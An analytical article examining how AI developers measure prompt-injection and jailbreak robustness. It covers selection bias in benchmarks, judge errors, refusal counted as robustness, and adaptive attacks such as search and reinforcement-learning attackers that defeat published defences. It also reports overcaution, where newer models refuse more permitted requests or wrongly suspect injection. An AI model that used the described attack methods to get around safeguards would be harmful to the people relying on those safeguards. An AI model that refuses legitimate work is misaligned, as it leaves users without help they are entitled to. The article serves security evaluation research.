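How much this matters is uncertain. GPT-Red could try drafts on GPT-5.6 and revise them, so GPT-5.6 did not face a fixed list of prompts. Attacks saved from GPT-Red's training also worked on older models that were not part of that training, which suggests that they exploit more than the quirks of a few defenders. But those models were weaker than GPT-5.6. In a separate experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained attackers against defenders that did not learn. These attackers did better against the defender they trained on and worse against others. Training a new attacker against GPT-5.6 would make the comparison fairer.

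### The test behind the sixfold claim

The technical paper doesn't mention a sixfold reduction, but the figure most likely comes from an experiment in which Wallace and colleagues ran GPT-Red against successive models in their "toughest direct prompt injection environments" and averaged the success rate over all attempts. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* describes a chart of OpenAI's prompt injection results from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6 Sol.

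The paper also compares GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.1 on six sets of direct injections. OpenAI's claim can't come from that comparison, because the claim refers to its best production model of four months earlier, and GPT-5.1 was already in the competition in late 2025.

The Hacker News (2026) identified the older model as GPT-5.5. However, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) is dated April 23, less than three months before the announcement, so an earlier release, perhaps GPT-5.4, would fit better. Resistance to GPT-Red improved with each release, so an older baseline gives a larger reduction.

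The failure rates are uncertain too, because OpenAI's claim could refer to more than one test. If it refers to the test with the 0.05% rate, the absolute reduction was only a quarter of a percentage point. But OpenAI may have meant its set of fake chain-of-thought attacks, which the paper counts among its hard evaluations. GPT-5.6 fails on 4.1% of those, so a model with six times as many failures would fail on about 25%, and the absolute reduction would be about 20 points.

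OpenAI may also have picked its "hardest" benchmark by how its own models scored, since a developer usually calls a benchmark hard when its current models fail on it. If OpenAI chose this one because the older model did badly, the comparison favors the newer model, as it favored B on the benchmark of A's failures. If OpenAI chose it because GPT-5.6 did badly, the comparison is biased against GPT-5.6, and the true improvement may be greater than sixfold.

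A relative reduction can look large when it is measured from a newly discovered weakness, as with the fake chain-of-thought attacks. OpenAI reported in its announcement that the success rate of these attacks fell from upwards of 95% on GPT-5.1 to below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. The paper's figures are 94.8% and 4.1%, a 23-fold reduction. This is real progress against a serious attack. But an attack that works 95% of the time on one model has little room to do better on the next, and the ratio doesn't account for undiscovered weaknesses in either model.

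Five of the six sets of direct injections came from OpenAI's own attack models. The sixth, TensorTrust, contains attacks that people wrote in an online game. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the machine-written sets are closer to the attacks used in training.

### OpenAI's case that the gains generalise

A test can overlap with training even when no prompt appears in both. The same attacker may have written the attacks for both, or the attacks may share a technique or a type of scenario. OpenAI argues that GPT-5.6 became better at resisting malicious instructions in general, and the company's best evidence comes from indirect injections that it kept out of training.

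Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out of training one dataset in each domain, such as web search, and every task in agentic coding, where a model edits files and runs commands. The coding test is especially informative because any benefit from training on GPT-Red's indirect injections had to carry over from other kinds of task. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and 89% in the best case.

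That still leaves failure rates of 11% to nearly 50%, hundreds of times higher than the 0.05% for direct injections. The two results don't conflict, because the first comes from indirect attacks, some of them chosen for their strength, while the second counts every query in a different set of scenarios. Grading errors also keep any model from getting a perfect score on some of these tests.

GPT-5.6 also resisted all of the human-written attacks from the competition, apart from one that the grader had wrongly counted as a success. This is good evidence that its resistance extends beyond machine-written attacks. But people wrote these attacks against models available in late 2025, so they could not have targeted weaknesses specific to GPT-5.6. GPT-Red, which could adapt its attacks to the new model, still succeeded in nearly 4% of attempts in similar scenarios.

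A smaller experiment supports the training method. Wallace and colleagues trained a smaller model against three kinds of attacker: a fixed one, a fixed one that could test its drafts, and one that learned through self-play. Self-play produced the most robust defender on direct injection tests held out from training. Results on another set of known attacks, on search and function calling, also support the method. According to the system card, GPT-5.4 resisted 69.7% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 91.0%.

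A model can also look robust because it refuses too much or has become less capable. OpenAI tested for both and reported that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected.

Together, these results make it likely that GPT-5.6 is more robust than its predecessors to attacks it did not train on. They are weaker evidence of the size of the improvement, because the sixfold claim concerns direct injections, where OpenAI held out the environments but probably used the same attacker for training and testing.

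### Benchmarks built from public competitions

Attacks from a public competition avoid some of this overlap, because the developer doesn't write them. The security firm Gray Swan has built two benchmarks from such attacks, which developers use to compare models. For the first, Agent Red Teaming (ART), thousands of people refined attacks against the models available at the time. Gray Swan then selected attacks that worked on several models. ART measures the chance that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 or 100 attempts.

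The second benchmark covers indirect prompt injection and came out of a series of competitions. In the round that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models for a prize pool of $40,000. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer. Participants saw the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which is more than most real attackers know. The organisers hid the models' names so that reputation would not influence which models people attacked.

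The competition produced 8,648 successful attacks. The organisers sampled up to nine of these for each combination of model and scenario, which gave a benchmark of 2,679 attacks. This rule selects more attacks made on weak models than on strong ones, because some strong models had few or no failures in a given scenario. Only 44 were made on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition.

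How well an attack works on other models depends heavily on which model it first beat. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also reports that attacks on robust models tend to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse.

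The mix of attacks can change the ratio between two models' attack success rates. Suppose attacks from strong models work 50% of the time on an old model and 25% on a new one, while attacks from weak models work 1% of the time on both. If strong models supply 44 of 2,679 attacks, the overall rate falls from about 1.8% to 1.4%, a 1.3-fold reduction. If they supply half, it falls from 25.5% to 13%, almost a twofold reduction.

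Anthropic uses a version of this benchmark from the first quarter of 2026, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Dziemian and colleagues report different numbers and planned to repeat the competition every quarter, so Anthropic's attacks probably come from a later round. According to the Claude Sonnet 5 system card, Anthropic and its partners removed duplicates and kept attacks that transferred well across the target models.

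### Why competition models and later models are not comparable

Sonnet 5 had a lower failure rate on the new benchmark than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic warns that the two results aren't directly comparable, because Sonnet 4.6 was one of the models that people attacked in the competition. The same applies to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In the opening example, if a tester keeps only the 500 attacks that beat both A and B, both models fail on the entire benchmark. A later model, C, could be just as weak overall and still fail on only some of the 500, because the tester didn't choose them for their success against C. C would then look more robust than A and B.

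Choosing attacks that transfer reduces this bias, since an attack that works on several models is less likely to depend on a quirk of one. It can't remove the bias, because the attacks were still selected for working on the models in the competition. It also discards attacks that work on only one model, which an attacker with a single target would look for. A good score on the benchmark is therefore stronger evidence of resistance to attacks that transfer easily than of resistance to attacks tailored to one model.

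Comparisons are sounder between models that were not in the competition. For this reason, Anthropic treats its results for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash as directly comparable with Sonnet 5's. Training data can still skew such a comparison. After the round that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the organisers gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, to help it improve robustness. A developer that trains on attacks like these may do better on the benchmark than one that doesn't, without an equal gain against new techniques.

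### Retiring a saturated benchmark

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to perfect that it can no longer separate them. Claude models have been near that point on ART for several releases, and Anthropic is replacing it with the newer benchmark as its main way to compare them with other developers' models. OpenAI likewise introduced harder tests of forbidden content after its earlier ones became relatively saturated.

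Replacing a saturated benchmark with a harder one lets developers find faults again, but the new results can't be compared directly with the old ones. For example, failure rates on an old benchmark might fall from 40% to 10% to 1% over three releases. On a harder benchmark, the third model then fails 20% of the time and a fourth fails 10%. Someone who reads only the figure first reported for each release will see 40%, 10%, 1% and 10%, and may wrongly conclude that the fourth model is worse than the third. Multiplying the reductions to get an 80-fold improvement would be just as wrong, because the last twofold reduction was measured on different attacks.

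Anthropic ran Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 on both benchmarks, which helps connect the two sets of results. However, Sonnet 4.6 was a target in the competition behind the new benchmark, so its result there is a poor basis for comparison. ART also goes up to 100 attempts per scenario, while Anthropic reports results on the new benchmark only up to 15.

CAISI argues that security evaluations must keep changing because real attackers keep looking for new methods and tailor them to particular defences. A developer that reported only ART would have a consistent series, but the latest results would show little beyond continued resistance to old attacks.

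### A rate against one known technique

A developer chooses attacks most narrowly when it measures success against a single technique. In June 2026, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. Their prompts got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5.

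Anthropic then trained a new classifier to detect the behaviour in Amazon's report. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the models' return, stated that the classifier blocked this specific technique in over 99% of cases. The company did not publish the number of cases, how they differed, or the success rate before the change. If the technique had always worked before, blocking 99% of attempts would be a hundredfold reduction in its success rate.

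Such a figure shows that Anthropic fixed the reported problem, but not that jailbreaks in general fell by the same amount. Suppose an attacker knows ten techniques, each of which works 20% of the time. Blocking 99% of the successes from one of them lowers the average success rate from 20% to about 18%, and an attacker who switches to another technique still succeeds 20% of the time.

Anthropic limited its claim to the technique in question, as did Poireault's (2026) press report, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Anthropic also distinguished narrow jailbreaks, which unlock a specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of harmful behaviours. It considered Amazon's technique minor because less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities.

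The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't give a rate for these false alarms, so readers can't tell how much usefulness it gave up to block the technique.

Success rate is only one part of a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic and several partners are drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks, and the proposed version has four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many harmful tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could learn it. Success rate mainly affects the effort criterion, since a jailbreak that works on the first try takes less effort than one that needs many retries.

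### What selected attacks are good for

A set of past failures is the right tool for detecting regressions, where a new version brings back a fault the developer had already fixed. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes how the company turns the results of human testers' attacks into automated tests it can repeat on future models. A failed test shows the developer that an old weakness has returned, but a model that passes may still have new weaknesses that the tests don't cover.

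Selecting attacks that often succeed also saves effort. At a success rate of 0.05%, 20,000 attempts produce about 10 successes, which is too few to reveal much about why the model fails. If the developer concentrates on attacks that work 20% of the time, the same number of attempts produces about 4,000 successes. The developer can use these in training and can more easily tell whether a change to the model helped.

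OpenAI discloses this kind of selection in its tests of forbidden content. It built the tests around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, which helps it find faults, and warns that the error rates don't represent average use. To estimate how often faults occur in average use, it sampled past conversations at random and had the new model write the final reply.

A tester can also correct for selection by keeping a record of the attacks left out of the benchmark. In the opening example, B fails on 500 of the 1,000 attacks that beat A. The tester could then test B on 900 attacks drawn at random from the 9,000 that A resisted. About 50 would succeed, which implies about 500 among all 9,000. Adding these to the first 500 gives an estimated 1,000 failures for B, the same as for A.

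## Why the same models give different ratios on different benchmarks

Even after correcting for selection, two benchmarks can give different ratios for the same pair of models. In mid-2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 on five tests of indirect prompt injection. Sonnet 5 is newer, but it belongs to a cheaper line of models and isn't a direct successor to Opus 4.8. On one test, attacks succeeded 34 times less often against Sonnet 5, but on two others it did no better than Opus 4.8.

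The table gives results with extended thinking and without safeguards, and adds Claude Mythos 5 for comparison. Gray Swan built the shared benchmark from competition attacks. Its figures are the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, while the other rows give the share of attempts that succeed.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 | Ratio, Opus 4.8 to Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
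| Browser use | 31.5% | 0.93% | 34 | 29.7% |
| Coding | 7.03% | 0.31% | 23 | 0.45% |
| Computer use | 7.14% | 2.25% | 3.2 | 0.82% |
| Shared benchmark, 15 attempts | 5.5% | 5.9% | 0.9 | 2.6% |
| Live bug bounty | 0.19% | 0.19% | 1.0 | not tested |

The relative reduction in attack success from one model to another depends on the test as well as on the two models, which statisticians call an interaction. If each model had a fixed weakness w and each test a fixed severity s, and the attack success rate was always w × s, then dividing one model's rate by the other's would cancel s, and every test would give the same ratio. The ratios of 34, 3.2 and 0.9 rule this out.

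The ratio also depends on the model's settings. With thinking switched off, it rises to 60 in the coding test, falls to 18 in the browser test, and falls to about 1 in the computer-use test, where the rates are 6.21% and 6.04%.

Chance accounts for some of the variation. The computer-use test has only 14 scenarios, and the attacker broke seven on Opus 4.8 and four on Sonnet 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference on the browser test, where the counts were 81 and 9 out of 129, is too large for that.

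### What differs between the five tests

In the browser test, Anthropic used attacks by professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their faults. It kept the 129 environments out of training, and a program in each one checked whether the attack worked. For coding and computer use, it used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves through search, reinforcement learning and human insight.

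Shade's preparation for the coding test may have widened the gap. The attacker practised on the same 40 scenarios against an earlier set of models before Anthropic ran it on newer ones. That set included Claude Sonnet 4.6, so Anthropic warns that the model's rate of 12.71% isn't directly comparable. Anthropic gives no such warning for Opus 4.8, which was probably not in the set. But Opus 4.8 may still share more weaknesses with those earlier models than Sonnet 5 does.

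Anthropic later reported that Claude Opus 5 lowered the attack success rate on the shared benchmark's fixed list of attacks to 2.0%, so a lack of room for improvement doesn't explain why Sonnet 5 did only about as well as Opus 4.8 there. The two models were also about equally robust on Gray Swan's older benchmark, ART.

The bug bounty was a one-week competition in which expert red-teamers attacked the models live for prizes. It had 11 new scenarios: four for tool use, four for coding, and three for computer use. Gray Swan hosted the competition and hid the models' names. Attack success rates ranged from 0.19% for the two most robust models to 14.29% for the weakest.

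Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 tie at 0.19% overall, but their rates differ on some surfaces, the kinds of task in which an agent can encounter an attack. In coding, attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.1% against Sonnet 5, a fourfold reduction. In tool use, none succeeded against Opus 4.8, while 0.35% succeeded against Sonnet 5. In computer use, attacks succeeded against both models 0.07% of the time, or about once in 1,400 attempts, so some of these figures may be based on only a few successes.

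Each participant could submit at most one successful attack per scenario per model, and this rule can shrink the ratio between two models' attack success rates. Suppose an attacker has 50 attempts at each of two scenarios. One never breaks, and the other breaks on half of attempts against an old model and a tenth of attempts against a new one. If the attacker uses every attempt, the success rates are 25% and 5%, a fivefold reduction. If the attacker moves on after the first success, the old model yields one success in about 52 attempts and the new model one in about 60. The rates are then 1.9% and 1.7%, so most of the reduction disappears.

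Anthropic's own coding test had no such limit. In each scenario it broke, Shade succeeded about 24 times on Opus 4.8 but only three or four times on Sonnet 5. It broke 23 scenarios on Opus 4.8 and 7 on Sonnet 5, a ratio of 3.3, which is close to the bounty's fourfold reduction for coding. Repeated successes in the same scenarios may explain much of the difference between the 23-fold reduction in Anthropic's test and the fourfold reduction in the bounty.

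They can't explain the browser result, where the ratio is still 9 when counted by scenario. This is the largest improvement, and it is on the one surface that only Anthropic tested. The bounty and the shared benchmark don't include browser use as a separate surface, so these outside tests neither confirm nor contradict the result.

The bounty confirms that Sonnet 5 improved on its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. Attacks succeeded 1.41% of the time against Sonnet 4.6, about seven times the rate for Sonnet 5. Live attackers could look for weaknesses in each model, so this comparison is fairer than the coding test. However, the reduction was 33-fold in coding and only 2.4-fold in tool use.

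### Changing only the attack

Anthropic's five tests differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of any one difference. Franco (2026), of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, held more of these factors constant in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. Franco tried to jailbreak Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 with the same 7,826 harmful requests, attacker model and panel of judges.

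The reduction from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 still varied with the kind of attack. It was 1.7-fold for tree search, in which an attacker model tries many versions of a prompt and develops the most promising ones. It was 7-fold for persuasion, in which the attacker rewrites the request once with a plausible justification. It was 4.7-fold for fixed disguises such as ciphers, although both models resisted more than 99.8% of those attempts.

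The ratio also depended on the topic of the requests. On cybersecurity requests, tree search produced 83 confirmed jailbreaks against Opus 4.8 and only 4 against Fable 5, a 21-fold reduction. On requests about information and politics, such as writing disinformation, the count rose from 29 against Opus 4.8 to 39 against Fable 5.

### Models that change places

For Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, the choice of benchmark affects both the size of the ratio and which model appears more robust. In the browser test, attacks succeeded 32 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Sonnet 5. Attacks succeeded more often against Sonnet 5 than against Mythos 5 in the computer-use test, by a factor of 2.7, and on the shared benchmark, by a factor of 2.3.

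The computer-use result is weak evidence for the reversal, because Shade broke four of the 14 scenarios on each model. The shared benchmark is better evidence. The ranking of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 also changes between tests. Anthropic found Opus 5 more robust than Sonnet 5 in computer use and on the shared benchmark, but less robust in browser use and coding.

Which model looks safer on average depends on how much weight the browser test gets. The mean of the four rates in the table is 2.3% for Sonnet 5 and 8.4% for Mythos 5. Without the browser test, it is 2.8% for Sonnet 5 and 1.3% for Mythos 5. The weight should depend on what the buyer plans to do with the model. Safeguards matter too, since no browser attack succeeded against either model when Anthropic switched them on.

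Mythos 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 also varied by benchmark. Its attack success rate was about a sixteenth of Opus 4.8's in the coding test, but only slightly lower in the browser test, at 29.7% compared with 31.5%.

### GPT-5.6 on the shared benchmark

When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026, it also published results for OpenAI's models on the shared benchmark. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% against its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The ratio is 1.04, so this test showed practically no improvement.

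This is consistent with OpenAI's sixfold claim, which concerns direct injections, but it is a reason not to treat that figure as evidence of progress on prompt injection in general.

The three GPT-5.6 models also rank in the opposite order on OpenAI's in-house test of indirect injection, according to the results that TechRepublic reported.

| Model | OpenAI's in-house test, per attempt | Shared benchmark, 15 attempts |
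|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Training may explain the disagreement, since GPT-5.6 trained on GPT-Red's attacks and, according to OpenAI, became highly resistant to them. If the smaller models learned to resist GPT-Red in particular, they would resist its attacks better than attacks written by people. But GPT-5.6 also resisted the human-written attacks from the 2025 competition, so human authorship alone can't explain the disagreement. The shared benchmark also differs in having newer scenarios and attacks from a later competition.

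Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and it chose to publish a comparison in which its own models came out best. It also tested Claude models without safeguards but tested other developers' models through their public services, which may include safeguards. Any effect of that difference would favour OpenAI. The benchmark has broader backing, since Gray Swan built it with two government institutes and several developers.

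A later figure from OpenAI gives more reason to trust the comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives GPT-5.6 Sol a rate of 27.0% on an enlarged version of the benchmark with 1,810 attacks. The two versions aren't directly comparable, but OpenAI's result for its own model is worse than the one its competitor published.

### From GPT-5.6 to GPT-6

The tests again gave different results for GPT-6 Astra, although this time both showed progress. On OpenAI's in-house test of indirect injection, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of attacks and Astra resisted 99.79%. The failure rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, an 18-fold reduction. On the enlarged shared benchmark, the failure rate fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, a 3.2-fold reduction.

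The in-house figures count single attempts, while the shared benchmark allows 15 per scenario, which can shrink the ratio between two models. If every scenario were equally hard and attempts were independent, the shared benchmark's 27.0% and 8.5% would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, a ratio of 3.5. That is still far below the in-house ratio of 18. Scenarios of unequal difficulty could change this estimate, but the gap more likely comes from the different attacks the two tests use. OpenAI continued to train its models against automated attackers like the ones in its in-house test.

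Even the 3.2-fold reduction may come partly from safeguards rather than from the model itself. OpenAI states that Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. If GPT-5.6 Sol was tested with weaker safeguards or none, that difference accounts for part of the improvement.

Astra resisted 99.99% of attacks on the direct injection test, which OpenAI now considers saturated. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed about 0.05% of the time, so the failure rate fell about fivefold, to 0.01%. At such low rates, rounding alone makes the ratio uncertain. A published 0.05% could be between 0.045% and 0.055%, and 0.01% could be between 0.005% and 0.015%, so the true ratio could be as low as 3 or as high as 11.

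Press reports have also given the 99.99% figure for GPT-6 Sol, a less capable model in the same family. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reported that it resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. The indirect score is second-hand, because Cross took it from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card, and it shouldn't be confused with Astra's 99.79%. Cross also dated OpenAI's report to October 7, although OpenAI's change log records the addition of GPT-6 Sol on September 22.

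If the second-hand figures are right, the improvement was much smaller outside the flagship model. GPT-6 Sol's failure rate would be 2.87%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's would be 1.3 times as high. Cross also gives GPT-6 Luna a score of 95.80%, a failure rate of 4.20%, which would be worse than GPT-5.6 Luna's 2.94%.

### When judges misclassify outputs

Two benchmarks can also give different ratios because their judges make different mistakes. Judge error can't explain the 34-fold ratio in the browser test, where a program checks whether the attack worked. It matters more for jailbreaks, where the judge is usually another language model.

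In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), Leo Schwinn and co-authors compared four such judges with human labels. They attacked four open models in five ways and collected 6,642 outputs that people rated for harmfulness. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time.

That finding covers only outputs that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which the team selected to save labelling effort. This left out nearly all of the plain refusals that most failed attacks produce. Refusals are easy to classify, so the judges would have been right more often on the full set of outputs. The study shows only that the judges are unreliable on difficult cases, but those cases determine the attack success rate when most attacks fail.

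The errors also differed between models and attacks. When users asked directly for harmful content, one judge correctly classified 45% of a Llama model's answers and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. Differences like this can distort comparisons between models.

Suppose two models both fail on 2% of attacks, and the judge catches 90% of those failures. The first model refuses briefly, and the judge miscounts 0.5% of its safe answers as harmful. The second explains at length why it won't help, and the judge miscounts 4% of its safe answers. The measured attack success rates are 2.3% and 5.7%. A developer who replaced the second model with the first could report a 2.5-fold reduction, although the true rate was still 2%.

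Schwinn and co-authors correct for false alarms by multiplying the measured success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that are harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N, an attack that tries many altered versions of a request, had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. This is probably because false alarms accumulate over many attempts.

This correction can only lower a rate. A full one would also divide by the judge's recall, the share of harmful outputs that it catches:

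true rate = measured rate × precision / recall

The labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* cover only flagged outputs, so they can't show how many harmful outputs the first judge missed. If the judge's precision and recall were both 50%, its false positives and misses would cancel out and the measured attack success rate would be correct.

Using several judges helps less than one might expect. For some kinds of request, the judges in the study agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Franco used five judges from different developers and counted a jailbreak only if at least four agreed. The strictest of the five found 20.0% of the outputs flagged by an initial judge harmful, and the most lenient found 66.5% harmful.

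Franco had added a later point release, Fable 5.1, to the comparison, and its ranking against Opus 4.8 depended on how many of the five judges had to vote that an attack succeeded. When one vote was enough, attacks succeeded slightly less often against Fable 5.1 (9.91%) than against Opus 4.8 (10.39%). When all five judges had to agree, attacks succeeded three times as often against Fable 5.1 (4.11%) as against Opus 4.8 (1.37%). Fable 5 had the lowest rate under every rule.

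### Refusal mistaken for robustness

A model that refuses every request can't be jailbroken, but it is also useless. In the MLCommons benchmark, three of the eight systems gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than when given the same harmful requests undisguised. Maple and colleagues suggest that these systems may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, regardless of what it asks for, though judge errors or real robustness could also explain the result.

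Franco found that, across the tree search and persuasion attacks, Opus 4.8 answered 91.0% of prompts, Fable 5 answered 56.1% and Fable 5.1 answered 76.4%. The table shows each model's attack success rate over all prompts and over only those it answered.

| Attack | Prompts counted | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | All | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| | Answered only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
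| Persuasion | All | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| | Answered only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 under tree search nearly disappears when unanswered prompts are excluded. Franco concludes that Fable 5 was mostly declining to answer, and was no harder to break when it did answer. Under persuasion, Fable 5 keeps a more than fourfold advantage, so there it seems to have become better at recognising harmful requests that come with a plausible justification.

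There are good reasons to count the unanswered prompts. Every request in the study was harmful, so silence was an acceptable response and meant that the attack had failed. Leaving these prompts out also means that each model is scored on a different set. If Fable 5 stays silent on obvious attacks, the ones it answers are better disguised, and we would expect more of them to succeed. The success rate over all prompts is therefore the better measure of protection against these attacks, though the rate over answered prompts helps explain where the protection comes from.

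Franco did not test how Fable 5 responds to harmless requests, so we can't tell whether its silence is a fault. If it also left many of those requests unanswered, the silence that lowers its attack success rate would also make it less useful.

Fable 5.1 answered more often than Fable 5 and was also easier to jailbreak. Across both kinds of attack, persuasion and tree search, the success rate roughly tripled from 2.72% to 8.19%, making the newest model easier to jailbreak than Opus 4.8, at 5.76%. Answering more often explains only a small part of the increase, because persuasion still succeeded more often against Fable 5.1 when only answered prompts are counted. However, successful tree search attacks on child-safety requests fell by almost half.

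The size of the increase is uncertain because Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success rates for all attacks, whereas the increase was much larger for persuasion than for tree search. But a persuasion attack is a single message that the attacker can't revise, so its success may depend more on how well the attacker writes. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would show how much of the increase came from the change of attacker.

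Some developers do measure whether extra refusals affect permitted requests. When Anthropic tested its coding agent, Claude Code, Sonnet 5 refused 92.37% of malicious requests, up from 76.60% for Sonnet 4.6. But it also failed to help with 8.45% of permitted requests, up from 2.67%. Anthropic's staff also reported during trials that Sonnet 5 was too quick to suspect prompt injection. A model like that will do well in a test that contains only attacks, but it will ignore legitimate instructions in some users' files.

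OpenAI found a similar trade-off when it tested how GPT-6 Sol handles questions about biology. The model gave unsafe answers to 0.2% of the most dangerous requests, down from 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a 28-fold reduction. But it also refused 3.6% of harmless requests, up from 1.1%.

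## What happens when attackers adapt to the defence

Suppose there are 10,000 ways to word an attack, and 3,000 of them work against an undefended model. A new defence blocks all but 10 of those. A tester who tries wordings at random will see the attack success rate fall from 30% to 0.1%, a 300-fold reduction. But an attacker who can tell from the model's responses which attempts came close may still find one of the remaining 10 and reuse it repeatedly.

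The tester in this example measures an attempt-level rate, an average over a fixed set of attacks. The attacker cares about the best result within a budget of attempts, which is measured by a scenario-level rate. That rate depends on the attacker's skill as well as the number of attempts, because the attacker chooses each attempt after seeing how the earlier ones went. Security against the best possible attack is called worst-case robustness. No test can measure it directly, because a better attacker might succeed where the one in the test failed.

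A defence can sharply reduce the success rate of fixed attacks and still do little to stop an attacker who adapts over many attempts. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested Meta-SecAlign, a 2025 method that trains models to ignore instructions in untrusted data, on the AgentDojo benchmark. In AgentDojo, an agent carries out tasks such as managing files or booking travel, and the attacker plants text in the material it reads. Meta-SecAlign lowered the success rate of the benchmark's fixed attacks against the open model Qwen3.6-27B from 26.9% to 2.2%, a 12-fold reduction. The team then let an automated attacker make up to 800 attempts in each of 80 scenarios, learning from its failures. It succeeded in 65 scenarios without the defence and 63 with it.

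### Broken defences for image classifiers

Researchers encountered the same problem earlier with image classifiers, which are programs that recognise images. An adversarial example is an input, such as a photo, with small changes that make a classifier mislabel it. Attackers usually find these changes by following the gradient, which shows how the classifier's output responds to a small change in each pixel.

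In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and circumvented seven. Those seven hid or distorted the gradient that standard attacks rely on, so the attacks failed and the classifiers looked robust. But images that fooled the classifiers still existed, and the team found them with techniques that work around an unusable gradient.

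By 2020, adaptive attacks had become the standard test for new defences. Even so, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented thirteen published defences whose developers had all made some attempt at an adaptive test. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. The team concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated and must be tailored to each defence. A developer's own adaptive test may therefore miss an attack that someone else later finds.

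Adversarial training, in which developers attack a model while training it and teach it to resist the attacks they find, has held up better. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), it still withstands adaptive tests of image classifiers, but it scales poorly to large models, gives little protection against other types of attack, and makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary images.

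### Twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published language-model defences against adaptive attacks, as the earlier studies had done for image classifiers. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

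The team used four families of attack. In each, the attacker repeatedly proposes attacks, scores the results, and keeps and revises the best attempts. Gradient-based attacks use the model's internal values to choose words. Reinforcement learning trains an attacker model, as it did with GPT-Red. In search attacks, a language model rewrites the most promising attempts, for up to 800 tries per scenario. The human attacks came from an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

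The table shows how the search attack did on AgentDojo against seven of the defences, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model. The last column gives the median number of attempts before the first success, leaving out scenarios that the attack never broke.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Search attack | Median attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text | 28% | 99% | 14 |
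| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Protect AI | Filters suspicious text | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | Filters suspicious text | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Model Armor | Filters suspicious text | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 20 |

PIGuard and MELON stopped every fixed attack, but the search attack still succeeded in most scenarios, usually within a few dozen attempts. PIGuard resisted the search attack best. However, the agent completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it.

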